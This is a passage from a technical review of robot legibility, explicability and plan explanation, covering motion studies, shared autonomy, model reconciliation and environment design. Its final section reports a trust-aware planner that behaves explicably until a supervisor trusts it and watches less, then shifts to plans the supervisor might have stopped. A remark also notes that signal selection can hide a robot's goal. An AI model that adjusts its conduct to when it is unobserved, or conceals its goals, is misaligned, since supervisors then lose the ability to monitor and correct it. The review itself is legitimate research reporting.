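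Pooling people's judgements may still be harmless for familiar activities such as driving, where most people have learned the same conventions. In the car study, four drivers scored almost every plan. A plan's three distances are the same for all four, so they can't account for any disagreement among the drivers. If the $R^2$ of 0.90 refers to the individual scores, the drivers must have mostly agreed on which plans made sense, even though they held different views about the rules. Pooling is riskier for a new kind of household robot, because people have had little chance to form common expectations of it.

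## Revealing the goal through motion and plans

Explicable planners mostly assume that the observer knows the robot's goal, but often the observer doesn't. Suppose a robot arm starts reaching for one of two bottles that stand close together on a table. A person who wants the other bottle needs to know early which one the robot will take. An efficient reach doesn't help much if it would look much the same for either bottle.

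*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that moving as people expect can conflict with making a robot's intentions clear. Roboticists had tended to assume that motion that did the first also did the second. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives a fuller account and compares the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, with little effort, but write more carefully for other readers.

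### How an observer infers a goal

The account is based on the principle of rational action from developmental psychology, which holds that people, including infants, expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. A robot can represent efficiency with a cost function $C$, which describes what the observer thinks the robot tries to keep low. If the observer knows the goal, they expect the lowest-cost path to it, and a path's predictability falls exponentially as its cost rises. If they don't know the goal, they have to infer it from the path.

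Dragan and Srinivasa model this backward step with Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal $G$, given the path so far, is proportional to how likely that path would be if the robot were heading for $G$, multiplied by how likely $G$ seemed beforehand. To find out how likely the path would be, they consider all the routes from the start to $G$ and ask what share of them begin this way, counting cheap routes exponentially more than expensive ones. Adding up every possible route is impractical, so they let the cheapest route stand in for the rest. For a robot that started at $S$ and has reached $Q$, the result is

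$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot \frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)} \cdot P(G)$$

Here $\xi_{S \to Q}$ is the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, $P(G)$ is the prior probability of $G$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of all the goals add to 1. The fraction is 1 if the path so far is part of a lowest-cost route to $G$, and it shrinks with every unit of unnecessary cost.

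Legibility is the probability of the true goal $G^*$, averaged over the whole motion:

$$L(\xi) = \int_0^T w(t)\, P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to Q(t)})\, dt$$

Here $Q(t)$ is the robot's position at time $t$, and $T$ is the duration of the motion. The weights $w(t)$ add up to 1 and give early moments more influence. They are often proportional to the time remaining, $T - t$.

In this example, the robot starts at (0, 0), its true goal is at (3, 4) and a rival goal is at (−3, 4). Each goal is 5 units away. A path's cost is its length, and the observer initially thinks both goals are equally likely.

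If the robot moves one unit straight toward its goal, it reaches (0.6, 0.8) with 4 units left and has wasted no distance. The rival goal is now 4.82 units away, so a robot heading there would travel 5.82 units in all, wasting 0.82. The two goals therefore get weights of $e^{0} = 1$ and $e^{-0.82} = 0.44$, and the observer gives the true goal a probability of $1/1.44$, or about 0.69.

If the robot moves one unit sideways instead, to (1, 0), the true goal is 4.47 units away and the rival is 5.66. The waste is 0.47 for the true goal and 1.66 for the rival, which gives weights of 0.62 and 0.19. The probability of the true goal is now about 0.77. The sideways step is inefficient for both goals but much more so for the rival, and the observer infers the goal by comparing the two.

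The whole path through (1, 0) is 5.47 units long, about 9% longer than the direct one. At constant speed, with weights proportional to the time remaining, its legibility score is 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the direct path. The higher score comes from the early part of the motion. After three units of travel, the observer is slightly more certain of the goal on the direct path (0.96 compared with 0.95). The detour is less predictable, however, because to an observer who knows the goal, it is only $e^{-0.47} = 0.62$ times as probable as the direct path.

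Whether the two properties conflict depends on where the goals are. If the rival goal were behind the robot, at (−3, −4), a straight step would give the true goal a probability of 0.88 and a sideways step only 0.77, so the direct path would also be more legible. The direct path is also best when the true goal is the middle one in a row of three, since any bend would suggest one of its neighbours. The conflict also depends on scale. If every distance in the original example were halved, the straight step would give 0.60 and the sideways step 0.64, so the robot would have to exaggerate more to make the observer as sure as before.

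To find out whether people also see the conflict, Dragan and Srinivasa made slow videos of three characters reaching for one of two nearby objects. The characters were a point on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person whose head was cropped out. Each character took one path with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score. Of the 432 participants recruited online, some sketched the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it, while others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal.

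People recognised the goal sooner and more reliably on the legible paths. A score combining speed and correctness averaged 6.75 on the legible paths and 5.73 on the predictable ones. Guessing at a random moment would have earned 2.5. The difference between the two types of path was significant (p = 0.019), but path type accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

The ratings of expectedness were less consistent. On average, people rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference was clear for the point. The researchers also claim a difference for the person, but their printed p-value of 0.28 doesn't support this and may be a typo for 0.028. People rated HERB's legible path at least as expected as its predictable one.

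The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and each expected a different motion. One thought its large hand would have to swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. No single cost function would have matched all five expectations. Since the formula for legibility uses the same cost function, a wrong guess about it also distorts the robot's estimate of what the observer has inferred.

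### Why exaggeration needs a limit

Nothing in the formula makes the robot stop at (1, 0). The further it goes sideways before turning toward its goal, the surer the modelled observer becomes:

| Robot goes sideways to | Length of whole path | Probability of true goal at that point |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5.47 | 0.77 |
| (2, 0) | 6.12 | 0.91 |
| (3, 0) | 7.00 | 0.96 |
| (10, 0) | 18.06 | 0.996 |

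At (10, 0), the robot is further from its goal than when it started, and its whole path is 3.6 times as long as necessary. Yet this path has a legibility score of about 0.93, well above the 0.81 for the modest detour. The score is high because of the normalization by $Z$. The path is a terrible way to reach either goal, with weights of about two in a million for the true goal and eight in a billion for the rival. But the model divides the first weight by the sum of both, which makes the true goal almost certain. A real person would probably conclude that the robot was broken or going somewhere else. Lepers and colleagues let their observer also consider that the robot is acting at random, which would allow for this kind of doubt.

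*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) keeps the model but applies it only to paths with a cost of at most $\beta$, a limit called a trust region. The robot looks for the most legible of these paths. In the example, a limit of 5.5 would allow the path through (1, 0) but not the one through (2, 0). The limit applies to the cost the observer has in mind, so it doesn't by itself keep the motion safe. In one simulated scene, the program moves the path closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because passing on that side distinguishes the two goals.

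They tested seven limits with the point on the screen, from the fully predictable path up to $\beta = 320$, and obtained 297 usable answers. They expected legibility to rise and then fall, but it rose until $\beta = 40$ and then levelled off. With the largest limit, most people either answered almost immediately or waited until the end, when the answer was obvious. This suggested that the middle of the path confused them, but the test could not show this because it let people choose when to answer.

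They therefore showed another 90 people exactly half of a path and asked them what the goal was, how confident they were, and how strongly they believed the robot was heading for neither object. People were more confident at $\beta = 40$ than at 320. (The p-value appears as 0.45, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.02.) They also believed much more strongly at 320 that the robot was heading for neither object (p < 0.001). These results support the limit, but the value of 40 comes from one simple scene with a moving dot, so a designer would have to find the right value again for another robot or layout.

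### Revealing the goal of a task

Most household jobs consist of separate actions, and an action can leave the robot's goal ambiguous even when its motion is clear. A robot told to make tea might start by filling the kettle, which it would also do for coffee. If it takes out the tea first, a person watching knows that it is making tea. This order makes the robot more legible and takes no more effort than the other.

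*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes several approaches to planning that reveals a robot's goal. In 2018, MacNally and colleagues proposed "transparent planning", in which the robot tracks how each action would change an observer's beliefs about its goal and picks actions that make the goal recognisable. Miura and Zilberstein did something similar in 2020 for actions with uncertain results, adding the observer's beliefs to a Markov decision process. Both approaches use the same model for the robot and the observer, so neither handles an observer who is mistaken about what the robot can do.

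Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati allowed for an observer who perceives only part of what happens. On this approach, a plan is legible if the signals that reach the observer leave only a few goals possible, ideally one. Suppose the person is in the next room and hears only the cupboard door. If the tea and the coffee share a cupboard, taking out the tea first no longer reveals anything. The robot might fetch the teapot from its own squeaky drawer instead. (The same technique can hide a goal, by choosing signals that fit many.)

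These approaches need specially built planners. Persiani and Hellström use existing ones, which read tasks in a standard planning language called PDDL. Their program has three steps:

1. A planner produces up to 200 different plans that achieve the robot's goal in $M_R$.
2. The program translates each plan into the observer's model of the robot, $M_R^H$, and estimates after every action how probable each candidate goal looks.
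3. It selects the plan with the best average legibility, minus a penalty $\gamma$ for each unit of cost.

For the second step, the program runs the planner twice for each goal $g$. One run finds the cheapest plan for $g$, and the other finds the cheapest plan for $g$ that contains the actions $\pi$ observed so far. The ratio of the two costs shows how sensible those actions would be for a robot with that goal:

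$$R(\pi, g) = \frac{\text{cost of cheapest plan}}{\text{cost of cheapest plan containing } \pi}, \qquad P(\pi \mid g) \propto e^{R(\pi, g)/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the observer reacts to differences. In the example with two goals, $R$ is 1 for the true goal and 0.86 for the rival after the straight step. After the sideways step, it is 0.91 for the true goal and 0.75 for the rival, so the gap is again wider for the sideways step. Because $R$ is a ratio, it is the same whether the distances are in metres or centimetres.

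The researchers tried the program on nine standard planning problems, with ten random versions of each and four candidate goals. The table compares the chosen plans with the lowest-cost ones for five of the problems. A value of 1.32 means the chosen plan's score or length was 1.32 times that of the lowest-cost plan.

| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, $\gamma$ = 0.01 | Length, $\gamma$ = 0.01 |
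|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Plans on the campus can be made more legible with little extra length, but on the grid even much longer plans are hardly more legible. In the blocks and logistics problems, the program could raise the score by going through loops of actions. A penalty of 0.1 removed nearly all the extra length but also nearly all the extra legibility.

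The program selects from only 200 candidate plans, which may not include the most legible one. The lack of human participants is a larger limitation. A score three times as high doesn't mean that people would guess the goal three times as often, and Persiani and Hellström leave open whether their ratio reflects how people judge legibility at all.

### Learned generators with adjustable legibility

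A robot can learn to generate legible paths from examples instead of searching for one each time. Recent work does this with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to example paths and learns to remove it. It can then turn pure noise into a new path step by step. Extra inputs, such as the goal and the desired legibility, guide the result.

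Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, built a motion generator whose legibility can be set from −1, the most ambiguous, to 1, the most legible. They generated many curved paths and scored them using only the position of the robot's hand at each moment. A path scores higher the closer the hand is to the true goal compared with the other goals, and early positions count most. They then ranked the paths by score to assign each a value between −1 and 1. A second diffusion model turns the chosen path into commands for the robot.

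In a task with two blocks, the legibility of the paths rose smoothly with the dial setting. At the top setting, the program roughly matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier program that produces only highly legible paths. The researchers describe 0 as the most predictable setting, but because the scale comes from a ranking, 0 is the path in the middle of that ranking. Whether people would expect that path depends on which curves the data set contains. All the tests were run in simulation, without human participants.

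*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses the robot's style from the layout of the scene, so no one has to set a dial. The program draws an ellipse that covers most of the space between the robot and its goal and extends a little beyond the goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the program treats the scene as ambiguous and generates a legible path. Otherwise it generates an efficient one. The main diffusion model is unchanged, and two small add-on networks learn the styles, one from the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other from the most efficient fifth.

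The researchers scored the paths in simulation, for an arm that reaches for blocks and a wheeled robot that crosses a room. Their overall score rewards distance from the wrong goal when the goals are close together and efficiency when they are far apart. With the arm, the new program scored 0.58 in ambiguous scenes, compared with 0.61 for Legibility Diffuser, and 0.74 in clear scenes, compared with 0.43. This measure favours a program that switches between the two styles, so the lead in clear scenes is not surprising. The program also ran on a real arm, where it took about five seconds to compute a motion, but the researchers did not ask anyone to guess the goal. Both generators have therefore been shown to produce the intended shapes, but the evidence that these shapes help people still comes from older experiments with other methods.

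### When people and robots share a task

Guessing a robot's goal from a video only approximates working with the robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), people worked alongside a robot and had to act on the goal they thought it was pursuing. The study compared legible motion, predictable motion and purely functional motion, which only has to reach the goal and avoid collisions. Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion. Functional motion could harm coordination, which made the task less efficient and lowered people's opinion of the collaboration. This early result was important because the study measured how well people and the robot worked together, as well as how well people guessed the goal.

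*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) applies the idea to a robot that has no goal of its own. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers what they want and helps them reach it. The main intended users are people with motor impairments. When two objects lie in nearly the same direction, an efficient motion doesn't show the person whether the robot has understood, so they may keep steering when they could let go, or notice a mistake late.

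The robot therefore has to reveal its belief about the user's goal. Since the user may do anything at the next moment, it can't plan a whole path in advance and instead scores each small movement $a_R$ on its own:

$$\mathcal{L}(a_R) = \log \pi_H(a_R \mid s, \theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} \pi_H(a_R \mid s, \theta)$$

Here $\pi_H(a_R \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that a person who wanted object $\theta$ would make this movement in state $s$, and $\theta^*$ is the object the robot thinks the user wants. The score is high if the movement fits $\theta^*$ much better than the next most plausible object. The robot balances this score against progress toward $\theta^*$. It also takes more control as it becomes surer and gets closer. The user's share falls from 60% toward 20%, and if the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

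Twenty people tried the system in a two-dimensional simulation with two objects close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked participants whether the robot had understood them and which object the robot had inferred they wanted.

| | Ordinary assistance | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the robot's inferred object correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
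| Intuitiveness (1 to 10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration (1 to 10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With two objects, 54% is close to chance, so the ordinary motion revealed almost nothing about the goal. Raising legibility from medium to high made the robot more intuitive but no better to work with, and some participants found it too assertive.

Another 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance raised the rating for intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 and reduced the force of people's joystick input by 27%, but the average trial took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. For safety reasons, Liu and colleagues did not pause the real arm to ask people what they had understood, so the direct evidence of understanding comes from the simulation. The reduced joystick input is consistent with that evidence, because people can steer less when they see that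 the robot has identified their goal.

Neither experiment directly tested what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's mistake could then be harder for the user to ignore. The clear motion should make the error easier to spot, but the user has to overcome the robot while it has most of the control.

### Which intention to show, and to whom

In most of this work, the thing to reveal is a destination. That suits an arm reaching for a bottle, but people who meet a robot in a corridor rarely care where it will end up. They want to know on which side it will pass. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared the two kinds of intention in a laboratory hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long. Forty-five participants, mostly students in their early twenties,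 walked back and forth putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot kept coming the other way at 0.33 m/s. Everyone met the robot under five strategies:

- **No signal:** the robot avoided collisions and headed for its end of the hallway.
- **Destination:** it made clear which end it was heading for.
- **Fixed side:** it made clear that it would pass on a side chosen at random beforehand.
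- **Adaptive side:** it predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other.
- **Social momentum:** it exaggerated whichever way of passing was already emerging from both their movements.

| Strategy | Competence (1 to 9) | Early clearance (seconds) | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
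| No signal | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

"Early clearance" is how long before their closest point the person and the robot were already on course to pass at least 0.8 m apart. People also sped up and slowed down less under the three strategies that signalled a side than under the other two. Participants complained that the robot ignored where they were when it used the destination strategy.

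The destination strategy was bound to do badly. The only possible destinations were the two ends of the hallway, and the robot was visibly driving toward one of them. The efficient path was already the most legible one, so the signal gave people no new information and kept the robot in their way. The comparison shows that a robot's motion can be perfectly legible but convey only what people already know.

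It is harder to say how much the other strategies improved people's understanding. Participants gave much the same answers for all five when asked whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot's goal was. Goyal and colleagues added early clearance afterwards as a behavioural substitute, but it depends on how both the person and the robot move. A robot that swerves early will score well even if the person has understood nothing, and the strategies with the longest clearance were also those under which the robot did more of the avoiding. The benefit may come partly from clear signals and partly from the robot getting out of the way. The strategy with a fixed, random side does rule out the possibility that the robot was merely keeping to the side people customarily use.

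The same researchers tested whether legible motion still works when people are distracted. A new group of 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They reported about twice the mental demand of the first group and walked more slowly, at 0.96 m/s compared with 1.11 m/s. Each person met the robot under three conditions: no signal, the adaptive side and social momentum.

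The distracted participants did not rate the three strategies significantly differently, but they moved differently. Early clearance was 2.35 seconds with social momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive side and 0.81 with no signal, and people walked significantly more smoothly with social momentum than with no signal. The title says that distraction modulates the effects of legible motion, but a direct statistical test found no evidence that it changed how much the strategies helped. That does not show that they helped equally with and without distraction, particularly because the robot moved at about a third of walking speed, which gives even a distracted person plenty of time.

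A planner can represent inattention by dividing the costs in the observer's inference by a number $\lambda$, which makes cost differences between goals matter less. In the example with two goals, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 lowers the observer's belief after the sideways step from 0.77 to 0.64. Goyal and colleagues leave it to future work to have the robot estimate $\lambda$ while it moves. It isn't obvious how the robot should use that estimate. It could exaggerate more for a distracted person, but someone who looks up halfway through will see a strange path without having seen how it began.

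The list of possible goals is another weak point, because the robot's designer has to supply it. In most of the experiments, people had two goals to consider and were told or could see what they were. In a cluttered kitchen, a person may consider a dozen objects, including some that the robot isn't programmed to pick up. If the robot bends its path away from a red cup to show that it is reaching for a different cup, it can look as if it is reaching for the bread knife. If the knife isn't on its list, the robot will count the bend as clear evidence for the cup it is reaching for.

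Legibility also depends on where the observer stands. Suppose a person at (10, 0) is watching the robot in the example. Its sideways step to (1, 0) brings it straight toward them, so from ten units away they may hardly notice that it has moved, let alone that it has ruled out a goal. The direct step would be easier to see because it takes the robot across their field of view. The basic formula gives both steps full credit, as if the observer were watching from above. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) and Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022) added the observer's viewpoint or field of view to the calculation, which requires the robot to know where the person is and which way they are looking.

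## Changing what people expect through explanation, layout and experience

The robot with the damaged wheel can still do what the person expects, though less efficiently. If the wheel came off, the robot couldn't reach the switch, and no plan would meet the expectation. The alternative is to change what the person expects. The robot can explain its plan, a designer can rearrange the place where it works, and people can learn from watching it.

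### Explaining a plan with few facts

Older planning programs explained a plan in terms of their own model, which helps an engineer who knows that model but few other people. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed that the robot should correct the observer's model of it instead. The robot keeps the plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in $M_R$ and looks for an explanation $\mathcal{E}$, a set of facts that makes $\pi^*$ optimal in the observer's model too:

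$$C(\pi^*, M_R^H + \mathcal{E}) = C^*_{M_R^H + \mathcal{E}}$$

The left side is the plan's cost in the corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model.

In the darkened room, the robot only has to tell the person that its damaged wheel raises the cost of crossing the room to 10. Using the switch then has a cost of 11 in the person's model too, so breaking the bulb becomes the lowest-cost plan.

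To find such facts, the program breaks both models into single statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". It starts from $M_R^H$ and changes one statement at a time to match $M_R$, checking after each change whether $\pi^*$ has become optimal. The smallest set of changes that makes $\pi^*$ optimal is a minimally complete explanation. The robot could instead list every difference between the models, but the list might be very long. If it listed only the differences involving actions in its plan, it would leave out the damaged wheel, because breaking the bulb doesn't involve crossing the room.

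A minimal explanation may stop working once the person learns more about the robot. Before the Fetch robot drives anywhere, it has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. A person who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm before it carries a block across the room, and the minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later hears that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to lack a step, because they still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. If the robot explains that too, its explanation will remain valid whatever the person learns next. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest explanation of this kind minimally monotonic.

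A person who accepts an explanation may still object to the plan. Once they know about the wheel, they may agree that breaking the bulb is the robot's optimal choice and still want a lit room with no broken glass. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could dispute the explanation and get the robot's model changed, but their method changes only the person's model.

The method also assumes that the robot knows $M_R^H$ and that the observer can plan as well as the robot can. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic for assistive robots, since users would have to describe everything they believe. Its system uses a language model to guess from the user's question where the user's model differs from the robot's. Another remedy, described in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*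 (2026), is to give an explanation that works for several possible user models at once.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation with people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*. In one part, 22 participants saw the true map of a damaged building, a route through it, and a teammate's outdated map. They had to convince the teammate that the route was the best one by marking corrections on the outdated map. The 12 people who could mark as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10, who were told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

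So people can explain plans this way, but the study doesn't show that they would do so unprompted, because the task was to correct a map. Participants were more convinced that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written remarks, and some compared the cost of the route with that of a particular alternative.

In the other part, 27 people played a commander with an outdated map and judged whether the robot's route was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer. But after a complete explanation the right answer was always "optimal", so they could have answered correctly just by trusting the robot. Better evidence comes from a few maps where some participants received an incomplete explanation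 that couldn't prove the route optimal, and they generally recognised this. Most participants also reported that their trust in the robot had grown, but the study had no comparison group without explanations.

### When to explain and when to conform

Explanations take up people's attention, and a robot in a collapsed building may have little bandwidth for them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, therefore have the planner choose the plan and the explanation together. The plan must be possible in $M_R$ and optimal in the corrected $M_R^H$. Among the combinations that meet these conditions, the planner looks for the lowest value of

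$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \left( C(\pi, M_R) - C^*_{M_R} \right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of facts in the explanation, and the bracketed term is the plan's extra cost over the robot's best plan. A high $\alpha$ makes the robot explain more and conform less, whereas in the objective for explicable planning a high $\alpha$ makes it conform more.

Suppose a robot can explain two facts and use its best plan, explain one fact and accept an extra cost of 2, or explain nothing and accept an extra cost of 6. The table shows the value of each option for three weights, with the lowest in bold:

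| Facts explained | Extra cost | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 0.4$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | **1.8** | 1.2 |
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 2.4 | **0.6** |

The robot explains both facts if $\alpha$ is above 0.5, neither if it is below 0.25, and one if it is in between.

Sometimes the robot has to explain something whatever the weight. In an example from the paper, a commander sends a robot to take a picture inside a collapsed building and expects it to use a passage that rubble now blocks. The robot's best route goes through a gap opened by the collapse, but justifying that route takes three corrections to the commander's map. Clearing the rubble from a different passage is a worse plan but needs only one correction.

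The search can be slow, because every set of corrections creates a new planning problem. With ten differences between the models, even a simplified version of the program took 93 minutes on one bartending problem. The objective also treats all facts as equally easy to understand. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that several explanations can tie for the shortest and that users don't value them equally.

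The user study for this planner used the same search-and-rescue game as the study of model reconciliation, and apparently the same 27 participants. (The paper reports 382 responses, although 27 people with 12 maps each would give 324.) On average, the robot's optimal plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact, and fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none.

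People asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable. They requested explanations of compromise and optimal plans about equally often, since both looked wrong on their own map. So a compromise shortens the explanation, but people are still puzzled at first. This comparison is based on only two maps, with 12 responses to compromise plans and 13 to explicable ones. About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even though the plan was the best one on their map. In 20 to 25% of cases, they didn't ask even though their map had a better plan. Real observers evidently don't find the optimal plan as reliably as the method assumes.

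*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, a more recent survey, directly measured how surprise affects the demand for explanations. Its 33 participants read about a kitchen robot that did something odd, such as going to the dishwasher when its user expected it to fetch the dirty cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, which would raise a probability of 50% to 77%.

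The same people found explanations most useful when they mentioned only the relevant circumstances, such as the dishwasher being closed. These explanations averaged 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.9 for those that listed the robot's beliefs at length and 1.6 for those that named only its overall goal. These results favour short explanations, although the participants judged written scenarios rather than a robot in their own kitchen.

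### Changing the layout

If the same misunderstanding comes up every day, it may be easier to remove its cause. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot waiter that serves two booths in a restaurant. The robot has to go around the tables because it can't pass between them, but the customers don't know this and expect it to take the short cut. If the restaurant puts up barriers at the gap, customers will expect the robot to go the long way round. The barriers change $M_R^H$, the customers' model of the robot, without changing the robot's route.

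Their program chooses the changes that minimise a weighted sum of three things: the cost of the changes, the cost of the robot's plans, and the surprise that remains. It assumes that surprise fades as people see the same odd behaviour again. If each visit causes $\gamma$ times as much surprise as the one before, the total over $T$ visits is

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

times the surprise of the first visit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten visits cause 6.5 times as much surprise as one. Suppose a barrier costs 30 and prevents a surprise worth 10 on the first visit. It isn't worth installing for a single visit, but over ten visits it prevents surprise worth 65. In a simulation of the restaurant, the program likewise chose no barriers when the robot served each customer once, but did choose them when it might serve the same customer ten times.

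Over very long periods, the result can reverse. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total surprise never exceeds ten times the surprise of the first visit, but any extra work for the robot adds the same amount every time. In a simulated delivery task, the available changes made the robot's plans longer. The program selected some of them for shorter periods but none for 50 repetitions.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried the program on standard planning problems, without human participants. In a block-stacking problem, the changes reduced the inexplicability score by 85% and made the plans 10% longer. In a grid problem, they reduced it by 59% without making the plans longer. But in practice, the grid changes would mean telling people that the robot can't move diagonally in certain places, which is an explanation rather than a change of layout.

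The researchers point out that a robot locked in a cage would be perfectly explicable, so the program also has to count the robot's costs. It doesn't count costs to anyone else, such as customers who want to walk between the tables.

### Learning from what the robot does

Even without barriers, regular customers will eventually expect the robot to go the long way round. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) models how an observer learns from behaviour. The observer assigns a probability to each of several models of the robot and updates these by Bayes' rule as the robot acts. The observer also considers that none of these models may be right. This hypothesis works like the hypothesis of random behaviour described earlier, and it becomes more probable when the robot does something that every other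 model makes very improbable.

In this framework, explicability is the probability the observer gives to at least one of their ordinary models being right. Legibility is the probability they give to the robot's true goal, or to some other true feature of the robot. Predictability is the probability they give to what the robot actually does next. The framework reduces to the usual definition of explicability when the observer has only one ordinary model and judges the finished plan, and to the usual definition of legibility when the observer is always certain that one of the listed goals is right.

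The observer's doubt also limits how far a robot can usefully exaggerate. In the earlier example with two goals, under the usual formula, the observer became surer of the true goal the further the robot went sideways. Suppose the observer also gives a constant weight of 0.01 to the hypothesis that none of the models is right. The probability of the true goal then rises from 0.76 at (1, 0) to 0.90 at (3, 0), but falls to 0.80 at (4, 0) and about 0.0002 at (10, 0). The weight of 0.01 is arbitrary, and Sreedharan and colleagues had run only preliminary studies of the framework with people.

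Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, use this kind of learning when the robot plans. They score a plan by how likely each action is according to the observer's beliefs at that moment, averaged over all $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{E}_A(\pi) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{M} P(a_t \mid M)\, b_t(M)$$

Here $b_t(M)$ is the probability the observer assigns to model $M$ at step $t$, and $P(a_t \mid M)$ is the probability of the robot's action under that model. The robot maximises this score minus a weighted plan cost.

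In one example, a robot has to collect four objects from a burning building. It avoids a long corridor near the fire because it is sensitive to heat. Its supervisor doesn't know about this sensitivity, but concludes from the robot's behavior that it stays away from fire. The robot's most efficient plan would next take it through a short passage close to the flames, which would now look inconsistent. A slight detour is a little less efficient but fits what the supervisor has just learned.

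Hanni and Zhang tested the idea with 60 people online, who followed the schedule of a simulated taxi one pick-up at a time. Distant guests paid twice as much as nearby ones. The participants believed that traffic was light, because the researchers had told them it was early morning, but in fact it was heavy. Each person saw one of three schedules:

| Schedule | Payoff | What people concluded about traffic |
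|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the taxi | 5.2 | Mixed views |
| Matches the initial expectation | −2.4 | Light |
| Takes learning into account | 4.2 | Heavy |

The schedule that took learning into account earned almost as much as the optimal one and gave people the right idea about the traffic. People found it less mentally demanding than the optimal schedule (p = 0.016). The difference from the schedule that matched their initial expectation was less certain (p = 0.064). Hanni and Zhang report no ratings of how much people expected each pick-up, so the evidence that their schedule was explicable comes from the planner's own score.

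A robot that works for the same person over many tasks can also build up trust. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) considers a supervisor who watches the robot less often the more they trust it. For each task, the robot can choose an explicable plan, its optimal plan or a compromise. An explicable plan raises trust by one level. The optimal plan also raises trust if the supervisor isn't watching, because they see only that the robot has done the job. If they watch the robot follow its optimal plan, they may lose trust and stop it. In one simulation, a supervisor with a trust level of 0.26 out of 1 watches 74% of the time, and one with 0.76 watches 24%.

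The robot treats the trust levels as the states of an MDP and calculates which kind of plan to use at each level. The resulting policy typically uses explicable plans until trust is high and optimal plans after that. In a simulation of a Mars rover, this policy had an expected cost of 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always used explicable plans.

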